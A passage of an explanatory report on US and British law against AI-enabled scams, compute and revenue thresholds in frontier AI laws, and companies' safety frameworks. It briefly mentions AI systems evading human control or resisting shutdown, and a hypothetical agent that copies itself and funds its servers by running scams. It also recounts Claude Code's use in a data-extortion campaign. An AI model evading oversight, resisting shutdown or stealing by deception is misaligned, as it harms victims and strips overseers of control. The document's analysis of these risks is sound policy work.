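- The criminal. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, which U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026) records as introduced on March 4, would prohibit impersonating someone digitally in order to defraud. The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act would do much the same, and would make people disclose when an AI imitates a human in calls or texts.
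- The caller. The QUIET Act would require disclosure in AI robocalls and raise some penalties for AI impersonation.
- The platform. The SCAM Act would prohibit platforms from showing paid fraudulent advertisements if they had failed to take reasonable steps against them. The SAFE Platforms Act would make them verify advertisers and would let injured consumers sue, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Can Congress do something to stop online scams?*. It has one sponsor and one cosponsor.
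- The government. The GUARD Act would let local police spend federal grants on fraud investigations, and the AI PLAN Act would require a strategy against AI-enabled financial crime. Both cleared the House Financial Services Committee in May, as ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances ABA-backed bills on bank supervision, fighting scams* (2026) reports.

As these sources describe them, none of the bills would require a model's developer to prevent fraud. The FTC is also looking at platforms, and in September it announced that it would explore a rule against advertising systems that make impersonation scams worse, according to ABA Banking Journal.

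Much of this depends on an agency with the staff and the will to enforce it. A bill to put the FTC in charge of a national scam task force cleared a House subcommittee, but Representative Yvette Clarke warned there that the Trump administration had "systematically undermined" the agency, as FedScoop's *House advances bill putting 'undermined' FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* reports. Erin Houchin, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, said that scams discovered by one agency never reach another because no agency has primary responsibility.

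### Banks and the British refund rule

Whether a US bank must refund a pensioner who loses money to a scam often depends on whether she made the transfer herself. The law generally requires banks to refund transfers that the customer did not authorise, such as when a thief logs in with a stolen password. If she makes the transfer herself because someone lied to her, the bank usually owes her nothing, even though the thief may have used the same script in both cases.

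Britain makes banks cover much of this loss. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse customers tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim and normally within five business days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The receiving bank pays because it gave the fraudster an account. A bank can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it can't refuse a vulnerable customer for negligence.

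Unlike the EU's ban on manipulative AI, the British rule applies whether or not the fraudster used AI, so a victim doesn't have to prove that a model wrote the message, which she could rarely do. The rule also gives banks a reason to delay suspicious payments and close fraudsters' accounts. But it doesn't cover international transfers, or money that a customer moves to her own cryptocurrency account and then sends to the fraudster. It also charges nothing to the social media company that carried the advertisement or the developer whose model wrote it.

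### What developers do without a legal duty

Developers control ordinary misuse mainly through their usage policies, which are part of the contract with each customer. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit using their models for fraud or unauthorized hacking. They train models to refuse such requests, use software to look for signs of abuse in conversations, and close the accounts of people they catch. Both publish reports on some of these cases.

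One of these reports, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a new tool to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

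If the criminal had demanded $500,000 from each of the 17 victims, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of SB 53's damage threshold. A person also directed the campaign, so it probably wouldn't be among the kinds of conduct the law lists, however much damage it caused. The criminal broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an American hospital that loses patient records this way is legally required to notify its patients. No US statute specifically required Anthropic to look for the criminal, close the accounts or publish the case.

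Enforcing a usage policy can stop a crime in progress, which prosecution rarely does. In this case, though, Anthropic acted after the criminal had reached 17 organisations. Someone who loses an account can also try to open another, switch to a competitor, or download a model to run on their own computer, where there is no account to close.

The reports are useful evidence that misuse happens but poor evidence of how much there is. Each company chooses which cases to publish, and a company that monitors badly will find less abuse than one that monitors well. The FTC could treat a false promise to keep scammers out as deception, which gives the policies a little legal force. That authority would not help much against a developer that kept the few promises it made.

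### Why paying for harm afterwards can be enough

The best-known economic argument for treating small and catastrophic harms differently comes from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating their conduct in advance. Four considerations decide which works better:

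1. Knowledge. If the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, liability lets them choose the right precautions.
2. Ability to pay. If the harm could exceed what the wrongdoer owns, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.
3. Escape. If victims often can't identify the wrongdoer, prove the case or bring a suit, the threat is again too weak.
4. Running costs. Courts do most of their work after something has gone wrong, while regulators have to supervise everybody.

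The first and last considerations generally favour liability, while the others can favour regulation. The incentive can be written as

expected payment = p × q × min(H, A)

where p is the chance of the harm, q is the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it, H is the size of the harm and A is what the wrongdoer owns. Liability gives the right incentive when this equals p × H, the harm that society expects.

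Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and its model could enable an attack that does $200 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $500 million would cut the chance of the attack from 2% to 1%. Society should want the safeguard because it avoids $2 billion of expected damage. But the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so the safeguard saves it at most $100 million, and a purely self-interested company would not buy it. The developer can pay for a $5 million loss in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it the right incentive to prevent that loss, provided the victim can win.

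The formula also leaves out harm that money can't repair, such as the deaths in a pandemic, after which there might be nobody able to pay or collect. This supports rules that apply before the harm occurs, such as the frontier laws' duties to plan and assess.

### The same test applied to scams

Shavell's first and last considerations favor liability over regulation for scams. Banks know their customers better than a regulator could, and nobody has to supervise every letter that a chatbot writes. The losses are also small enough for a solvent company to repay. But the fraudster is usually not a solvent company, and the chance of making him pay is tiny. If he steals $10,000 and has a 1 in 200 chance of having to return it, his expected payment is $50. Doubling the fine would barely change that calculation, while doubling the chance of catching him would at least double his expected payment.

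Many of the culprits are also abroad. IBC World News' *US House targets China-linked scam centres overseas* reports on a congressional investigation that identified Cambodia and Myanmar as major centres of online fraud against Americans. The networks used underground banks, cryptocurrency brokers and shell companies to move money across borders. The investigators also said that criminals had allegedly trafficked thousands of workers and used threats to force them to carry out the scams. Punishing the person who sent a scam message would therefore sometimes mean punishing a trafficking victim. The House has passed the Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act, which would create a task force against these networks.

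Shavell's argument therefore supports special rules for catastrophes, but it doesn't show that liability works for scams, where it fails too because the wrongdoer escapes. Shavell also thought that many risks call for both regulation and liability. The British rule fits his analysis well because it moves the loss to companies that victims can find, that can pay, and that can help prevent the next fraudulent transfer.

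### Should developers have a duty as well?

The argument for a duty is that developers meet the same conditions. The largest are easy to find and rich enough to pay. A developer may also see one account producing hundreds of versions of the same fake bank message before anybody has lost money, while a bank sees only one odd transfer. Developers already look for this kind of abuse, so a legal minimum would mostly affect the ones that do less. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, included AI liability rules in its recent plan for Congress, though the proposal covers more than fraud.

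The argument against making developers liable for scams is that a developer usually knows less about a particular fraud than the bank does. A request for a polite message about a security problem could come from a real bank, and the fraud only becomes visible when someone impersonates the bank and asks for money. A company that had to pay for every scam would refuse many honest requests and read far more private conversations. Fraudsters would move to downloadable models and small voice-cloning tools, whose makers might be impossible to sue. Victims would still struggle to prove which model wrote the message, or that the scam would have failed if the fraudster had used a decent template instead. A company might also stop publishing misuse reports if each one could lead to a lawsuit.

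These are strong objections to making developers pay for all fraud committed with their models. They are much weaker against a duty to act on what a developer already knows, for example by closing an account it has identified as fraudulent, keeping the records and responding to the police. This duty would require little guesswork and cause few extra refusals. Criminals could still move to other models, but banks have to close fraudulent accounts even though criminals can move to other banks.

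However, a duty based only on knowledge would reward developers that avoid looking for fraud. The FTC's 2024 proposal addressed this by including suppliers that had "reason to know", which would have covered a company that ignored obvious signs. It is still difficult to decide how closely a developer must monitor its users, since closer monitoring would catch more fraudsters but also expose more of innocent users' conversations.

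## Which models and developers face the strictest rules

Whether the US frontier laws apply to a model depends on the computing used to train it and the money its developer earns or spends. These figures are easy to check, but they measure danger only indirectly, and nobody has to show that a model is dangerous before the laws apply.

### Two tiers in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 first classifies models by training compute, setting the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. The count includes the original training run and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, so it can have duties before the model exists.

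SB 53 then classifies any of these developers as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding this classification by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

- Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and leave its staff free to report serious dangers.
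- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from models that it uses only internally.

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that ignored its duties would still be breaking the law, and a prosecutor might be able to use California's general law on unfair competition against it.

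The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but two companies with identical models can have different duties. The test also applies with a delay, so a company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not reach the upper tier until January 2028.

The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million to make by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so the training thresholds alone could miss capable models. The 2026 amendments replaced New York's tests with California's, which have no distillation clause. New York still goes further than California by requiring large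 developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and by allowing fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois uses the same tests in SB 315 and adds outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its own framework. These audits can reveal violations of the framework, but they can't do much if the framework requires very little.

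### The federal bill's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, keeps the 10^26 test but replaces California's single revenue threshold with paired thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Revenue and spending both cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. The table follows the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Size test, over 36 months | What the tier adds |
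|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the compute test | Public report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending | Continuing review by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

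Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. In the yearly audit, as in Illinois, the auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework. For the very large tier, an outside body that the bill calls an independent verification organization must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. So only the biggest developers would have an outsider judging the quality of their plans as well as whether they follow them.

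Unlike SB 53, the bill sets fines for every tier. A small frontier developer that failed to publish its report could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay.

The size tests also cover different companies. The table shows how both laws apply to four hypothetical developers, each with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and with revenue spread evenly over three years.

| Developer, with three-year totals | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
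|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $60 million revenue, $2 billion AI spending | Lower tier | Large |
| Software company: $9 billion revenue, $600 million AI spending | Large | Lowest tier |
| Research company: no revenue, $5 billion AI spending | Lower tier | Lowest tier |
| Leading laboratory: $15 billion revenue, $30 billion AI spending | Large | Very large |

The federal test handles the start-up better, because $2 billion of spending is a much stronger sign of an advanced model than $20 million a year of sales. The strangest result is that the research company could build one of the most capable models in the world, use it only internally, and stay in the lowest tier of both laws because it sells nothing. The bill requires a developer to pass both the revenue and spending thresholds, and requiring only one of them would fix this.

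The bill counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A company just below the threshold could therefore cross it by spending more on safety tests, though a company that has already spent most of a billion dollars is unlikely to skimp on tests to stay below it.

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years but may only "increase" them. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. Better efficiency is mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, because it lets a developer build the same ability with fewer operations. If models trained with 10^25 operations became able to guide a novice through making a pathogen,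 the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to change the law.

That could happen fairly quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate

compute needed after t months = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

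so an ability that first takes 10^26 operations takes about 3.5 × 10^25 a year later and 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. The estimate is rough, with a plausible halving time anywhere from 5 to 14 months, but even at 14 months the figure after two years is only about 3 × 10^25. A fixed compute line therefore catches the first model to gain an ability and misses most of the cheaper copies.

### SB 1047's way out for harmless models

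California's earlier bill, SB 1047, at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. This test would have covered more models over time, because each year developers could match 2024 performance with less compute. To avoid regulating harmless models, the bill included an exemption, which later drafts called the "limited duty exemption".

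The California Legislature's text of June 5, 2024 gave a developer two chances to claim the exemption. Before training, the developer could certify that the planned model would have no more general capability than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had an exemption. If it couldn't certify this, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. It could then train and test the model, and claim the exemption if the tests gave "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The developer also had to allow a margin for safety and for capabilities that later modifications might bring out.

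The developer certified all this under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake before training, it could report the error within 30 days of finishing the model and stop operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. An exemption was invalid if the developer overlooked a foreseeable risk, such as one that the maker of a comparable model had already identified.

The exemption would have made no difference to ordinary misuse. A model that could write perfect scam scripts but do nothing worse would have qualified for it, because the model had no hazardous capability as the bill defined the term.

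The first certification was optional, and a developer that skipped it could still train a model by accepting the protective duties. The text therefore doesn't support the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified but couldn't train it until it had decided. The Chamber had a better point about uncertainty. A company building the most capable model yet would have no safe model to compare it with, and would have to commit to the full set of duties without knowing whether it needed them.

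The committee removed the exemption in June 2024. It thought that requiring developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. It also argued that exempting some models above the compute threshold made little sense, because the bill was based on the assumption that such models were inherently risky. The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to set up a governance program and do a basic risk assessment.

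The argument from inherent risk is a weak reason to drop the exemption, because if compute is only a stand-in for danger, the law should exempt a developer that can show its large model is harmless. A better reason is that developers would have judged their own models, and a test that fails to find an ability is poor evidence that the model lacks it. Another is that the comparison used general capability, so a model with middling overall scores but heavy training in virology might have been exempted before anyone tested it.

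The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, defended the exemption as an excellent way of avoiding false positives, and complained that opponents had willfully misrepresented it. The post was about another change, which the June 5 text had already made. That text deleted the performance test and added a cost test, so the bill now covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. In effect the threshold became

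whichever is larger: 10^26 operations, or $100 million ÷ market price per operation

The post cites a rough estimate from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test already determined which models the law covered. If the price halved every two years, the threshold would rise to about 5.7 × 10^26 operations after four years. The law would have covered more models each year, but with the cost test it covered fewer. The blogger conceded that this might matter little in practice, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million.

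The committee thought that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, or that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, so it let a new state agency raise or lower the compute threshold starting in 2027. It also noted that a company that fine-tuned someone else's model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, although OpenAI said that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee estimated that those examples contained about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with the 13 trillion on which GPT-4 was reportedly trained.

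### Newsom's objection

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but imposes much lighter duties.

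Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its usefulness for everyday fraud. In 2024, models well below SB 1047's compute threshold could already write a fake bank message, and fraudsters can clone a voice with software far smaller than any frontier model. But the bill was not meant to prevent everyday fraud. Lowering the threshold would not have helped the pensioner, because SB 1047 did not treat a theft of that size as a critical harm.

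His argument is stronger for biology. A model trained mostly on genetic sequences can help design proteins or viruses with far less compute than a general chatbot needs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 accounted for this by telling companies to report general models above 10^26 operations and models trained mainly on biological data above 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't cover specialized biological models, whatever their compute, because a frontier model must be a foundation model, with broad training data and many uses. An attacker would probably still need a lot of laboratory skill to use a specialized model, whereas a general model can coach a beginner through the practical steps. That is a reason to worry more about general models, but it doesn't justify having no rule for specialized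 ones.

The evidence supports using a compute threshold for the most capable models. The abilities that most worry regulators, such as running a long cyberattack without help or teaching a novice advanced laboratory work, depend on general skill, which has so far grown with scale. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model that completed the simulated network takeover, came from one of the richest developers in the industry. A compute threshold will probably cover a model like that when it first appears.

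The strictest rules are much less likely to cover the open-weight models that follow the leading ones. Their developers publish the files, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and remove its refusals. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the gap at less than a year. Both figures rest largely on general benchmarks, which open developers may tune their models to do well on, so the gap in dangerous skills could be longer.

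Some open models take more than 10^26 operations and formally fall under the US laws, although a state attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a developer in China. Others will stay below that threshold through distillation and better algorithms. Either way, the special duties give defenders a head start of between a few months and a year, in which software companies can fix the flaws that the first model finds and DNA suppliers can tighten their screening. Once the files of an equally capable model are public, no framework or account closure can remove them from circulation.

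### Companies instead of models, or performance instead of size

Some scholars would base the rules on the company rather than on the number of operations used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering developers that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, for example around $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company's security, testing habits and internal use of AI affect all its models, and that it has become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A developer may release a dozen versions from one training run, and some gains now come from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

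A spending test would also cover a research company that sells nothing. It would be less effective at covering a small team that develops a dangerous capability at low cost, and it could burden a rich company whose models are unremarkable. Under the FRONTIER Act, spending determines how many duties a developer has, but only after one of its models has passed 10^26 operations.

Performance is the more direct measure, since it is closer to what people fear. A performance test could use general benchmarks, as SB 1047's first draft did, or tests of a particular hazardous capability, as its exemption did. But results arrive only after training, when a thief could already steal the model, and benchmarks go out of date within a year or two. A developer could also hold back a model's score to stay under the threshold. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested combining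 evaluation results with compute, cost, revenue and research spending. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, whose advice shaped SB 53, concluded that compute was the best of the cost-based measures but worked best combined with others.

The two kinds of test could work together. Compute or spending would determine which developers have to test their models for hazardous capabilities, and the results would determine which of them need the strongest safeguards. Companies already do something close to this voluntarily, but no US statute ties a legal duty to a particular test score.

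### Whether federal law would override the states

The choice of thresholds matters more if Congress stops states from setting their own. Several proposals would do that, but none has become law as of December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by one signatory, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, that used the 10^26 test and placed the heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million of revenue. The bill failed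 in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower than the June draft because it would block only "new substantive obligations" in the areas it covers, which are transparency, auditing and incident reporting. State fraud laws and other general laws would still apply, as would rules for companies that use AI and protections for minors. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the act would block laws already in force, though Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the three state laws.

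If the clause displaces those laws, the software company in the table would benefit most. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require it to publish a safety framework, although New York's does not take effect until January 1. The federal bill would not require one, because the company spends too little on AI. Each increase in the federal thresholds would exempt more developers, and state laws could no longer cover them.

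Trahan's November outline would make this a "floor", leaving more protective state laws in force. The software company would keep its state duties, and the start-up would gain federal ones. If one law covered more companies and the other imposed more duties on each, a court or an official would have to decide which was more protective.

The industry wants uniform rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at a December 1 panel that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. That may be true of AI laws in general, but it is a weak complaint about frontier laws, which almost never apply to small businesses and use nearly the same thresholds in all three states. At the same panel, Fiefia suggested that Congress handle catastrophic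 risks that cross state lines and that states keep responsibility for fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

President Trump has tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither step overrides a state law, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

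The November elections made a broad federal override of state laws less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, and the Democrat rewriting the leading bill now favors a federal minimum that states can exceed. Until a federal law passes, the thresholds in California and Illinois stay in force, and New York's take effect on January 1.

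## The capability levels that companies set for themselves

California's SB 53 requires developers that meet its compute and revenue tests to look for dangerous capabilities in their models. The law sets a threshold for how severe a harm must be, but leaves developers to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous.

Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, one of which is "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how it acts on the results, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The law sets no minimum standard for these thresholds, so a developer could apparently meet this requirement with a threshold that no model will reach for ten years.

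The July 2025 draft set no standards for these plans but required developers to describe them "in specific detail", according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law drops those words and adds a duty to comply with the published framework. Since each violation can cost up to $1 million, companies have a good reason to keep their commitments loose.

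Companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The table compares four of these frameworks.

| Framework | Level for hacking | What the level measures | Place of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical | What the model can do | None since persuasion was taken out in 2025 |
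| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Cyber uplift level 1" | Expected harm that the model adds | Partly under "harmful manipulation" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Version 3.0 dropped an undecided category | Not applicable | Usage policy |
| Meta, version 2 | Cybersecurity outcomes | Contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | A cybersecurity outcome in version 1 |

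### Levels based on ability and levels based on harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop hackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

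For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI rates a model High if it could give real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat. It rates a model Critical if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or could complete the whole process without people. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

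Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the hacking level when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional expected harm against a world without generative AI, so reaching this level depends on what attackers would do with the model as well as on its hacking ability.

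As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's. Suppose a model automates the search for software flaws, and defenders use it to fix most of them before attackers arrive. The model would have the ability that OpenAI measures but might not create the expected harm that Google measures. Google's measure is closer to what people fear, but OpenAI's is easier to check, because an outsider with access can watch a model break into a test network but can't observe expected harm. Since estimates of expected harm are so uncertain, a company that wanted to avoid its own threshold would find it easier to dispute whether a model had reached one like Google's.

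In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and another covers models that might evade human control. Google has no tracked level for hacking or manipulation, though it may add more levels. Its framework therefore covers a model that might enable a small chemical attack, but covers one that might enable costly cybercrime only if the risk is severe.

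Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control. Meta works out scenarios that could lead to each outcome and assesses how much a model would contribute to them. The framework's first version tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The second tests whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which is a much wider test, especially for crimes that people already commit without AI.

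Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats hacking differently from the other companies' policies. Until February 2026 it had a cyber category with no settled threshold, because Anthropic thought advanced hacking could pose serious risks but didn't yet know where to set the threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category without settling this, and the company kept testing for hacking skill with no commitment to act on the results. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 does cover cyberattacks.

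In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability, although its scaling policy had no threshold that required this. A company can therefore be careful without a threshold, but if Anthropic had decided to release the model, nobody could have held it to account under the policy.

### Where fraud fits

OpenAI used to have a capability level that fitted scams. Its original framework, from December 2023, included a category for persuasion, and the top level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had said at that time it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

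In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, explaining that many persuasion risks need society-level solutions and don't meet its definition of severe harm. It now handles them through its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its explanation mostly concerns politics and influence operations and does not discuss scams.

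The decision follows from the five criteria that OpenAI adopted in the same revision. The company tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud is certainly plausible and arguably measurable. It might be net new, since few scammers in 2021 had a cheap cloned voice that could hold a conversation. It fits the severity criterion poorly, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also fits the last criterion poorly, because losses build up gradually and banks can sometimes recover the money.

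OpenAI's capability levels take into account increases in the volume of hacking but not of fraud. The risk that OpenAI attaches to the High cyber level is that a model would automate and scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks", which mostly means more attacks of the kinds that already happen. There is a reasonable case for treating the two crimes differently, because hacking can also shut down a power grid and a scam can't.

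OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is also far above the law's. SB 53's threshold is 51 people or just over $1 billion, while OpenAI's "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply at least 2,000 people or $200 billion. The framework would give OpenAI no reason to track an ability that could cause $5 billion of damage but never $200 billion, even if the law treated the risk as catastrophic. OpenAI wrote the framework before SB 53 passed. Its biology and cyber levels would probably catch most dangerous models anyway, because they describe abilities, but it has no such level for fraud.

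Google comes closest to covering scams. Its harmful manipulation level applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, resulting in severe expected harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company introduced the category in September 2025 and was testing for it with human participants. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

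A scam could fit the level if the model itself talks to the victims. If a chatbot posing as a bank persuades thousands of pensioners to move their savings, it is changing beliefs and behaviour in a context that surely has high stakes for them. But the change has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so a scam in which a criminal reads out a script the model wrote would probably fall outside the level. Google decides which contexts count as high-stakes.

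The harm must also be severe. Adding up expected harm would let many small frauds count together, which SB 53's single-incident rule prevents. But Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that harm that happens regularly is not severe, and fraud happens more regularly than most harms. If Google used their definition here, the manipulation level would hardly ever apply to scams. Google also recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model at this level, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Much the same reasoning keeps fraud out of the special laws.

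Of the four companies, only Meta has named fraud as a possible catastrophe. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* reports that Meta's first framework, from 2025, included automated scams and fraud among its threats, along with attacks on unknown software flaws and the development of biological agents. Meta put large-scale scams under cybersecurity. The second version has no separate area for fraud, so scams can count only as a cybersecurity outcome, if at all. It also sets aside some outcomes that Meta wants to study before treating them as catastrophic.

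Listing fraud would have had consequences, because under the first framework Meta would stop developing a model at the critical level and would not release one at the high level until it had reduced the risk. But under the old "uniquely enable" test, a scam model would almost never have been rated critical, since fraudsters can run scams without one. Listing fraud would have much more effect under the newer test.

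When a company sets no capability level for fraud, it handles fraud through its usage policy and ordinary monitoring. It may do this well. According to OpenAI's framework, for example, OpenAI's other safeguards cover many harms below the threshold for severe harm. But such a company has no published point at which a model's greater skill at scams would require stronger safeguards or delay a release. SB 53 requires the company to publicly justify material changes to its framework, but no similar rule applies if it quietly relaxes its fraud controls.

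This leaves a gap even for conduct that SB 53 lists. Neither OpenAI nor Google has a level written for theft by false pretense that a model commits without meaningful supervision. OpenAI does mention related abilities in its "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. One covers models that complete long tasks alone, including "successful social engineering attacks", which work by deceiving people. Another covers models that survive and copy themselves, acquire resources, and commit crimes that "collectively" cause severe harm. An agent that paid for its own servers by running scams would fit that description, with its small thefts counted together.

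### OpenAI's High and Critical levels in use

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a launch as High capability in cybersecurity. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI made the model widely available but sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model and let security professionals apply for verified access.

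OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cyber capability. Almost immediately, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had used the model without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which OpenAI believed this model could not do.

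Both readings have some support in the text. The safeguard is listed without that condition, but the neighbouring description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy. A company that interprets its own ambiguous rule has an advantage, though, and SB 53 leaves any challenge to the state attorney general.

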